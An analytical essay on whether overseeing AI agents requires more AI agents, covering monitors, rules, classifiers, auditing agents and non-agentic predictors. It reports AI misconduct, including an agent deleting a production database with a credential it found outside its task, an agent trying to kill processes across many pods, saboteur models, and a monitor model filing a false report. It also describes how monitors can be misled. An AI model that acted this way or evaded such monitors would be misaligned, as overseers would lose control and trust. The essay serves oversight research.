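# Using AI Agents to Oversee AI Agents: The Paradox of Controlling Autonomy with More Autonomy

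## The argument that overseeing AI agents takes more AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running code, searching files or sending messages. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools that let it act on real computers. Businesses use agents to write software, handle customers and do research. Agents also make mistakes and occasionally do things nobody authorised, so the people who build and run them try to monitor them. Agents do so much that these people have handed much of the monitoring to other AI systems, some of them also agents. It is reasonable to ask whether it makes sense to address a worry about autonomous machines by adding more of them.

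### Agents, autonomy and oversight

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) treats the difference between an agent and an ordinary program as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it pursues harder goals, works in more complicated surroundings, copes better with the unexpected, and needs less human intervention. The last of these is closest to what people mean by autonomy, which is how much a system may decide and do before a person checks it. Autonomy in this sense depends on permissions at least as much as on the model. The same model has very little autonomy when someone must approve every command, and a lot when its owner leaves it running overnight with access to a company's servers.

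Suppose a software firm asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes invoices show the wrong date. The agent searches the code, edits three files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again, and offers a fix after a few hundred commands. Meanwhile, a second model reads the transcript, which records the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. It flags anything that looks wrong, such as the agent opening a password file unrelated to invoices. The coding agent is the worker agent. The second model is an AI overseer, specifically a monitor, which is an overseer that reads a worker's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks what looks wrong.

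People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how managers, engineers and AI researchers use the two terms and proposes a distinction. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, such as with a rule that stops the coding agent from touching the live invoice database. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and works mostly by finding failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid more. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm still needs some control, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent harm unless a person or system can stop the agent.

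Most writing on AI agents uses "oversight" more loosely, for observing and judging a system's conduct with the possibility of intervening. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards as oversight. In this broader sense, the second model oversees the coding agent whether it only flags commands or also blocks them. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, a model that blocks commands as the agent issues them is exercising control.

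A person could do the second model's job. She might approve each of the agent's actions before it happens ("human in the loop"), or let the agent run, follow its progress and step in when necessary ("human on the loop"). Requiring approval stops the agent from acting without her consent, but Shavit and colleagues point out that someone with many approvals to give must give each one quickly, and they worry that the process could become a rubber stamp. Supervising a running agent takes less of her time but protects less, because the agent may do damage before she reacts. For actions that are easier to undo, Shavit and colleagues also suggest a lighter measure, a ledger that the user reads afterwards. This would be enough for an edit to the code that prints the invoice date, but not for deleting the invoices.

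### The argument and its premises

The case for using AI to oversee AI has four premises:

1. AI agents do more than people can review.
2. Autonomy that nobody reviews carries unacceptable risk.
3. Only AI can review at the scale on which agents work.
4. Adequate review requires an overseer that itself acts with some autonomy.

It follows that controlling autonomy takes more autonomy, but the overseer then has the same property that made oversight necessary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on who is responsible for what agents do, objects that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. If unreviewed autonomy is unacceptable in the worker, it seems unacceptable in the overseer too, which would then need its own overseer. Whether anything can end this regress of overseers is a separate problem.

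Some of these premises are better supported than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the investigation that followed illustrates the first premise well. A small team from METR, an independent evaluator, had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). That was for one incident, examined after the fact. Supervising live agents leaves less time to read, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseeing agents can itself make people worse at it.

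Cases like that of PocketOS, a car rental platform, support the second premise. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company lost its production database and the backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) relies on the founder's own account of the incident. This single case shows that a routine error can lead to a deleted database in a few steps, but not how often this happens.

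How much autonomy is "unacceptable" depends on the setting. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) links the potential harm to an agent's access and the stakes of its task. Manheim and Homewood mention a text adventure game as a place where oversight is arguably unnecessary. So the second premise is true of some deployments, probably including most of those that people argue about, and the argument applies only where that premise is true.

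The third premise is plausible if "review" means judging whether an agent's actions made sense, but it is too strong if "review" covers every form of protection. Ordinary software can block the coding agent from the password file without any intelligence. Fixed limits like this control fuel injectors at speeds no human could follow, but, as Manheim and Homewood explain, they suffice only where designers can specify the relevant situations in advance. Nobody can do that for an agent that must deal with whatever it finds in a large body of code. A reviewer has to read what the agent did and judge whether it made sense, and if people cannot keep up, language models are the obvious candidates.

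I would be easy to accept the fourth premise without noticing how much it adds.

When a worker agent opens a password file, the transcript alone may not show whether it had a good reason. The overseer might have to look through the code, find out what the password unlocks and decide what to check next, which would make it an agent too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that fits this picture, starting with probes that read signals from inside the model, followed by a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Only some of these layers are agents, so only some of the review at this large developer requires an autonomous overseer.

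### Three readings of the conclusion

"Controlling autonomy takes more autonomy" can mean at least three things, and discussions slide from one to another.

The conclusion may mean only that oversight takes more AI, and the first three premises are enough to support that. The software firm could watch its coding agent with a classifier, a model that only gives each command a risk score. Spam filters are also AI that checks more messages than any person could, and few people find them paradoxical. A classifier can miss things and raise false alarms, which may be serious, but it cannot take actions such as deleting a database.

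The conclusion may mean that oversight takes more agents, which requires the fourth premise as well. In this case, the firm's overseer opens files, runs queries and chooses what to investigate. The paradox does apply here, but only if the overseer's autonomy is dangerous, which the four premises don't establish. An agent that can read everything but change nothing is autonomous, yet it can do much less harm than the worker it watches.

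None of the four premises supports the most dramatic reading of the argument, that oversight takes agents with more autonomy than those they watch. That reading needs a further premise, that an overseer must be at least as free to act as the worker, and there is little reason to accept it. The overseer's capability may matter, though. Shavit and colleagues note that a smaller, cheaper monitor may miss misbehaviour by a stronger agent, although recognising bad conduct may also be easier than producing good conduct. Even if the overseer must be more capable than the worker, a firm can have its best model read transcripts and give it no power except to raise a flag. A firm could also let an overseer halt any agent in the company and revoke its access, which would give it more latitude than any single worker, but that design choice does not follow from the argument.

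### A dilemma rather than a contradiction

When the firm adds a monitor, it runs more autonomous AI overall, but the coding agent can do less before something checks it. This isn't a contradiction, because no single system becomes both more and less autonomous in the same respect. Companies that hire auditors are likewise employing more people to check the people they already employ, and people don't consider that contradictory.

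The firm has three options, each with a drawback. It can leave the agent unreviewed and accept the risk. It can slow the agent to the pace of a human reviewer, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight can undermine agents' main benefit, their ability to work without a person. Or it can add an AI overseer, which has faults of its own.

An overseer is worth having if it prevents more harm than it adds. Suppose a firm's coding agents would cause ten serious incidents a year without oversight, and a monitor would prevent eight of them but cause one itself. The firm would then have three incidents instead of ten. Let *H* be the expected harm without oversight, *d* the share of it that the overseer prevents, and *A* the harm that the overseer adds. The expected harm with oversight is (1 − *d*)*H* + *A*, which is lower than *H* whenever *A* is smaller than *dH*. For a classifier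 that only raises flags, *A* is little more than the harm from false alarms, and the worry is that *d* is too low. For an agent that can shut systems down, *A* could be large. In practice nobody knows *d* or *A* well, which is why it is hard to decide whether to use an overseer.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes a related "paradox", the conflict between laws that require human oversight and agents whose purpose is to act independently. Its main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. AI overseers might lighten the work of those people, but they would not obviously satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

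### From Juvenal to ordinary practice

The question "Who will guard the guards?" comes from a satire against marriage that the Roman poet Juvenal wrote in the early second century. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and post guards, and Juvenal replies that a clever wife will start with the guards. Later writers mostly quote the line to point out that each guard needs another guard, but in the poem the first guards fail because the wife can win them over.

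In August 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, published *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They wrote that "AI needs to be guided by AI" and called the overseeing systems "AI guardians". They gave three reasons: AI systems keep learning after launch and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, they are opaque to humans, and they make more and more choices by themselves. One of their examples was a monitor in a self-driving car, in case the car learns to speed by watching human drivers. Their companion law article, *Keeping AI Legal*, likewise held that people need AI programs to help them oversee AI programs.

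The Etzionis did not think a guardian had to be more intelligent than the system it guards, provided that system could not outwit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. Their answer to the question of who guards the guardians was that people should have the ultimate say and that every system, including the guardians, should have an off switch. This is in tension with their own claim that no mortal can follow what these systems are doing in real time, because an off switch helps only if someone learns when to use it.

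In 2023, Shavit and colleagues suggested using AI to monitor language-model agents because users would not have time to read their agents' logs. The monitor could be a classifier or a model that reasons in words. They warned that using the same model as both agent and monitor might at least double the running cost, and that competition could tempt companies to skimp on monitoring. They also described a "recursive issue", in which an input that makes the agent malfunction may make the monitor malfunction too. This is closer to Juvenal's example of a wife who corrupts her guards than to an endless series of overseers. They considered the value of automated monitoring uncertain and left open how anyone could verify a monitor whose training was similar to that of the agent it watched.

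Companies began using agents to oversee agents anyway. *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Microsoft announced security tools, including a "Guardian Agent", that treat AI agents as potential insider threats. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described the arrangement as routine: "it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another", alongside traditional security and network monitoring ("frontier" means among the most capable available). The institute is concerned because, as the second premise holds, developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and agents have misbehaved in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

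The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes the practice slightly differently, stating that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. A language model that reads a transcript once and returns a verdict is more AI but hardly another agent. The two descriptions therefore support different versions of the argument, and the weaker version, that oversight takes more AI but not necessarily more agents, is the safer guide to what most monitors do. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models.

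## Why people cannot review all that agents do

The first premise, that AI agents do more than people can review, combines four limits: volume, speed, comprehension and attention. Agents may produce more than people can read, or act faster than people can respond. A reviewer may also read everything in time but not understand it, or be able to understand it but have stopped paying attention. Distinguishing these limits helps because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, a firm that hires more reviewers can read more transcripts, but its agents can still delete a database before any reviewer reacts.

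### Volume

Suppose a company has to check 1,000 transcripts of a million tokens each. At about 0.75 words per token, they contain 750 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 50,000 hours, which is about 25 years of full-time work for one person or a month for 300 people.

These assumptions are rough, but changing them doesn't help much. Transcripts contain copies of files and test results that nobody would read word for word. Even a reviewer who skipped 90% of the text would still need two and a half years. The example is also plausible, since METR had more transcripts than this from the Hugging Face incident alone.

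Agents doing everyday work also produce more text than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude and has rebuilt much of its own work around AI. It found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates by department. Reading one week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

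According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the estimates count only what agents wrote in sessions that employees ran interactively. They leave out the files and test results that the agents read, some of which a careful reviewer would want to see. Park also notes that Anthropic published no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. Anthropic is probably an extreme case, but its engineering figure is so high that a firm with a tenth of the output per engineer would still need one full-time reader per engineer.

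Managers don't read everything their human staff write, and few people think this makes management impossible. When agents produce more than people can read, someone or something has to choose what to review, and whether review fails depends on how good that choice is.

### Speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose effective control of a machine simply by being slow. A driver who reacts too late hits the wall, even if she understands the car perfectly and the brakes work. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps not until long after it had finished. He concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

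This problem can arise even when there is little to read. A person can read a transcript of three commands in seconds, but if the third command has already deleted the backups, reading it is too late to prevent the loss.

How often agents do more than people can review depends on how long they work without human intervention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's measurements of these stretches for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The problem was therefore concentrated in a small number of long stretches. These figures are almost a year old, and agents can now work on much longer tasks.

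In principle, speed is the easiest limit to remove, because a developer can make the agent stop and wait for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues treat human attention as a bottleneck, but Hochstein notes that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is safe from the standpoint of oversight, but its waiting doesn't mean that anyone is reviewing its work. It may have finished an hour ago and be waiting for its next assignment while its user is at lunch.

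### Comprehension

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether an agent acted sensibly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question.

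Someone could read that log in half an hour, but understanding the agent's decisions is harder. Passi and Singh argue that users often cannot work out from such records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. The relevant information is spread across several places, including plans, tool calls and the agents' memory. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

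Passi and Singh's own evidence comes from fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory work in a way scientists would accept. The team turns pieces of scientific practice into repeatable tasks, runs agents on them under preset conditions, and examines the outputs and logs. Passi and Singh followed the team's discussions and recorded how its members found failures.

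One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its numbers fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed if the team had looked only at the output. When the researchers went through the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

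People caught the error in this case, but they were experts with time to examine a small task that had a known correct method. A firm with thousands of unfamiliar transcripts has none of these advantages. The case is less an example of human review failing than evidence against checking only an agent's answer and ignoring what it did.

From cases like this, Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

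- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the system can do and how it is likely to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps.
- **Control:** she can direct its work, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Intervention:** she can stop, redirect or correct it before errors build up.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. However, builders of the systems that Passi and Singh observed emphasised intervention and sometimes control, and gave less support to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A study of one laboratory cannot show how common this imbalance is, but the claim that intervention depends on the other three doesn't require a large sample.

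### Attention and skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work by hand. Engineers automate a process because human operators are slow and make mistakes. But the engineers cannot automate all of it, so operators keep the parts that the engineers found too difficult, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

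People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is also difficult. When something unusual goes wrong, operators need skills they no longer practise and a sense of the current state of the process, which they used to get from running it themselves. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse, because operators get less practice and have fewer reasons to stay alert. An automatic alarm could monitor the process instead, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working properly.

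In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The user of an agent is often also its overseer. She wants the task finished, but the agent keeps asking permission to continue. After enough requests, she stops looking closely at what she is approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who loses concentration because too little happens, she loses it because she has to respond too often.

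Agents' requests also compete for people's attention. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents' requests sound equally urgent whether the problem is trivial or serious. Working out which requests matter also takes attention.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are reasonable for someone short of time, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation missed, or followed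 its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55% in scenarios where they could have checked the information they needed.

Reviewers can also lose their skill, though this happens more slowly. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. People who start their careers this way may never acquire that ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, the people best able to review an agent's code.

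Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight makes later oversight harder. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The evidence that people who oversee agents lose skill is still limited, and much of it comes from earlier kinds of automation, chatbot users and programmers' accounts of their own experience. People may also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while the agent's plan is still changing. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show how much skill people will lose. The argument that reviewers become inattentive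 is stronger, because it assumes only that a tired person faces a long series of requests.

### Reducing the workload

Developers and their customers set the review workload, which the argument so far has taken as given. They decide how many agents to run, what the agents may do without asking, and how much of the agents' work to show to people. If they could make the workload manageable but choose not to, people's inability to review everything results more from that choice than from human limits. This is the most serious objection to the premise, and its strength depends on how the workload would be reduced.

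Sampling takes the least effort. A company with 1,000 long transcripts could pick ten at random, which one person could read in about three months. If agents misbehaved in 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, the sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If an agent misbehaved in only one, the chance would be 1%, and the company would have to read half the transcripts to have an even chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it will probably miss a rare disaster, and it happens too late to prevent either.

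A company can make human review more effective by choosing transcripts according to risk. Simple rules are sometimes enough, such as reading every transcript in which an agent touched the customer database. But fixed rules miss risks that nobody anticipated, so a language model would probably have to choose many of the transcripts. Sampling would then reduce people's work by relying on an AI overseer, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

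Batching reduces interruptions by having the agent finish a sensible unit of work and present the whole change for review, instead of asking permission for each command. For the coding agent that fixes invoice dates, the reviewer would see the edits to three files instead of a few hundred commands. The edits are much easier to judge, but the reviewer would not learn from them that the agent had also opened a password file.

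Better interfaces could help people understand what agents do. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that matter for a particular task, instead of everything the system records. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. Because a walking fly alternates its legs, he could see at a glance whether the data still made sense. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between two programming languages.

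Employers can also give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them practice regularly without AI, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest. They propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them, although they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. These measures might make people considerably better at reviewing the transcripts they do read, but nobody can read 50,000 hours of text in a year.

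Limiting what agents may do is more promising because it reduces how much needs review, even if the agents write as much as before. If the coding agent works on a copy of the invoice software, with no passwords, customer data or connection to the outside world, the firm can ignore most of the agent's failed experiments and mainly has to check the change it proposes.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) ranks AI systems by autonomy, from models that only process an input to fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code without human constraints. It argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, that safety risks are the most worrying, and that developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated a huge Soviet missile attack and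 people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

The argument against full autonomy applies mainly to the most autonomous agents, but much less autonomous agents can also produce more than people can review. An agent that asks permission before every irreversible action is not fully autonomous, but it may produce a million tokens between requests. Rejecting full autonomy would keep people able to intervene, but it would not ensure that they knew when to do so.

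Tighter limits also take work, because someone has to anticipate what the agent will need and what could go wrong. Passi and Singh watched the biology team debate how much of the method to spell out in advance. Sparse instructions left more to the agent's judgement, and in one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with them. Detailed instructions took more preparation and, contrary to the lead researcher's expectation, used more tokens. Users who have to specify every important step may end up doing much of the job themselves.

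### Competition and cost

The usual objection to such proposals is that companies cannot afford them. At $50 an hour, reading the 1,000 transcripts would cost $2.5 million. A company that makes its agents wait for human review also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Passi and Singh find that market incentives often favour agents that finish tasks smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. Some developers have begun to let an AI system grant approvals in the user's place.

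One employee's remark is weak evidence about an industry, but the competitive pressure it describes is plausible. That pressure explains why companies are unlikely to reduce the workload voluntarily, though it doesn't show that they can't. It is also a much stronger argument against some remedies than others. Having a person approve the deletion of a production database adds very little work, because agents rarely have a good reason to delete one. Having a person approve every command would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Even if competition rules out approving every command, it is a poor reason to let agents delete production databases without approval.

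People cannot review everything agents do at anything like the current scale, but this matters less when they can concentrate on a few dangerous actions. Companies that limit their agents well will need less AI oversight than one would expect from the volume of transcripts. They will still need some wherever an agent must have broad access to be useful.

Competitors could also slow down together, which would remove much of the commercial penalty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes measures of how well the company oversees its agents, and Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers do coordinate. Laws requiring human oversight might also help, because they would bind every competitor at once. But a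 slowdown would have to be drastic to make complete human review possible, since the 25 years of reading would still take twelve and a half if agents produced half as much.

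## How much autonomy an AI overseer needs and what risk it adds

The argument's fourth premise is that adequate review requires an overseer with some autonomy. How far this is true depends on what the overseer has to find. Overseers range from fixed rules, which have no autonomy, to agents that can shut down other agents.

### Rules and sandboxes

A permission rule allows or forbids a type of action, such as deleting files outside a project's folder. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run anything without affecting what is outside. Both require control over the agent's surroundings but not access to its transcript. They are the most dependable protection against dangers that designers can name in advance, because an agent can't get around them by persuasion.

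Rules work poorly when the same command is right for one request and wrong for another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent picked out a batch on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also block a user who wanted them deleted.

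People also have to maintain rules, and they loosen the ones that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

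### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples of good and bad conduct, so it can recognise conduct that nobody could fully list in rules, such as the many ways of sending a customer list out of a company. Some classifiers need to see only the agent's commands. Others, called probes, read the internals of the worker agent's model, which outsiders usually can't access. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* considers probes promising because the signals they read reflect the model's reasoning and are hard for the model to control.

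A rule fails on cases its designers didn't anticipate, but a classifier can also fail on a case much like one it has already handled correctly. It needs examples of bad conduct to learn from, and developers may not know what a dangerous failure will look like. If they invent examples, the classifier may not recognise a real failure. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of bad conduct because it flags whatever is unusual. But a lot of unusual conduct is harmless, so someone still has to review what it flags.

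### A model that reads the transcript

A language model can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would look normal to a classifier that sees nothing else, but a model that also reads the request can tell that the user never named that job, which might belong to a colleague.

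This kind of monitor needs to read the user's messages and the agent's commands, either of which may contain confidential material. It could also read the agent's written reasoning. Experts interviewed by UK AISI disagreed about whether watching and controlling actions is enough to prevent harm, so it is unclear how much reading the reasoning would help.

A language model overseer adds a new weakness, because the text it reads can mislead it. Auto mode is a setting of Claude Code in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the transcript before this monitor reads it, so that the agent cannot argue for its actions. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return. In Anthropic's tests on overeager actions, the monitor did better without this material, perhaps because it had less to read. But without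 it, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

A simpler remedy than letting the monitor look things up for itself is to have ordinary software supply the facts. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, software now shows the monitor what work is unsaved. Before the agent sends code, software checks whether the destination is public. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had tested the monitor with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure describes everyday use. But the improvement counts against the fourth premise, because the monitor became better informed without becoming more autonomous. This approach works when designers know which facts the monitor will need.

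### An agent that investigates

An investigating agent decides for itself what to look at next, so it can follow leads its designers didn't anticipate. The best-documented examples examine models before release rather than agents at work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that Anthropic used to help audit its Claude 4 models. The researchers tested the agents by planting problems in other models and checking whether the agents found them.

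The first agent, an investigator, could chat with a model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which help people understand what goes on inside a model. It had to find a goal that the model had learned to keep secret, a task Anthropic had previously set for four teams of people. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

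Another agent built tests for a behaviour that researchers specified, such as flattering users. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

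Marks and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally. They also used the hidden-goal puzzle while developing the investigator, so its results on that puzzle may be inflated. However, the models behind these agents are well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

In March 2026, a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave an investigator agent 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models had learned not to disclose. Using only conversation, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. The best additional tools, which used another model to generate varied prompts, raised this above 50%.

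Some tools revealed good evidence when researchers ran them without the agent, but helped the agent little. It often used a tool five to ten times and then went back to chatting. It also followed false leads, and sometimes observed the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer. These are drawbacks of letting the overseer choose its own methods. A fixed procedure wouldn't abandon a useful tool after a few tries, though it couldn't follow an unexpected lead either.

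*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent alongside a person. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The agent put the models in simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor with two hours identified all three by reading the transcripts the agent had scored as most worrying.

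The agent had almost always noticed the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Still, the person could not have caught the saboteurs by reading existing records, because the agent had to create the situations in which they misbehaved. This is the strongest evidence that investigation helps, but none of the three studies measures how much, because none gave the same case to an overseer that could only read.

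An investigator also brings risks that a reader doesn't. It needs broad access to files and systems, may come across malicious instructions in what it opens, and writes its own account of what it found. In the sabotage study, one of the two supposedly harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor in a simulated task. Read-only access would stop an investigator from damaging what it inspects, but not from misleading the people who rely on its reports.

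### An overseer that can stop other agents

Giving an AI overseer the power to stop agents lets it act before harm happens, but doesn't help it detect more problems. It then has authority over other systems, so its mistakes can cause damage directly.

The damage from a false alarm depends on how much the overseer can stop at once. Auto mode's monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but it blocks only the single action and gives the agent the reason. The agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If every block ended the session instead, a session with 250 harmless actions would have about a 63% chance of ending needlessly, assuming that the errors are independent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to the user, or the process ends if no user can respond.

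An overseer with broader power to stop things is much more dangerous. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Claude was the worker agent, but an overseer with authority to halt everything could do similar damage if it misread one alarm.

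An overseer can have the power to investigate without the power to act on what it finds, or the reverse. The auditing agents investigate freely but cannot stop anything, while auto mode's monitor can block an action but cannot investigate it. The evidence for the fourth premise supports letting an overseer investigate autonomously, at least in hard cases, but does not support letting it act freely on what it finds.

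### Capability without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overseer that would be highly capable without being an agent. The paper identifies three ingredients of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Its "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have very little ability to act and no goals. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true.

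The Scientist AI would check another AI's proposed action by considering the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimating the probability that the action violates at least one of them. The system would reject the action if that probability were above a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are, and separate software compares the estimates with preset limits.

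Bengio and his co-authors don't trust ordinary language models with this job in the long run. These models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then to produce answers people approve of. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone made a claim, and work out separately whether the claim was true. Training would never reward it for what happened after people used its predictions, so it would have no incentive to understate a risk to get an action approved.

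Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this idea into a mathematical argument. They call a predictor dangerous if it would make serious harm too likely even when a guardrail withholds its riskiest outputs. Their main result has the form

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

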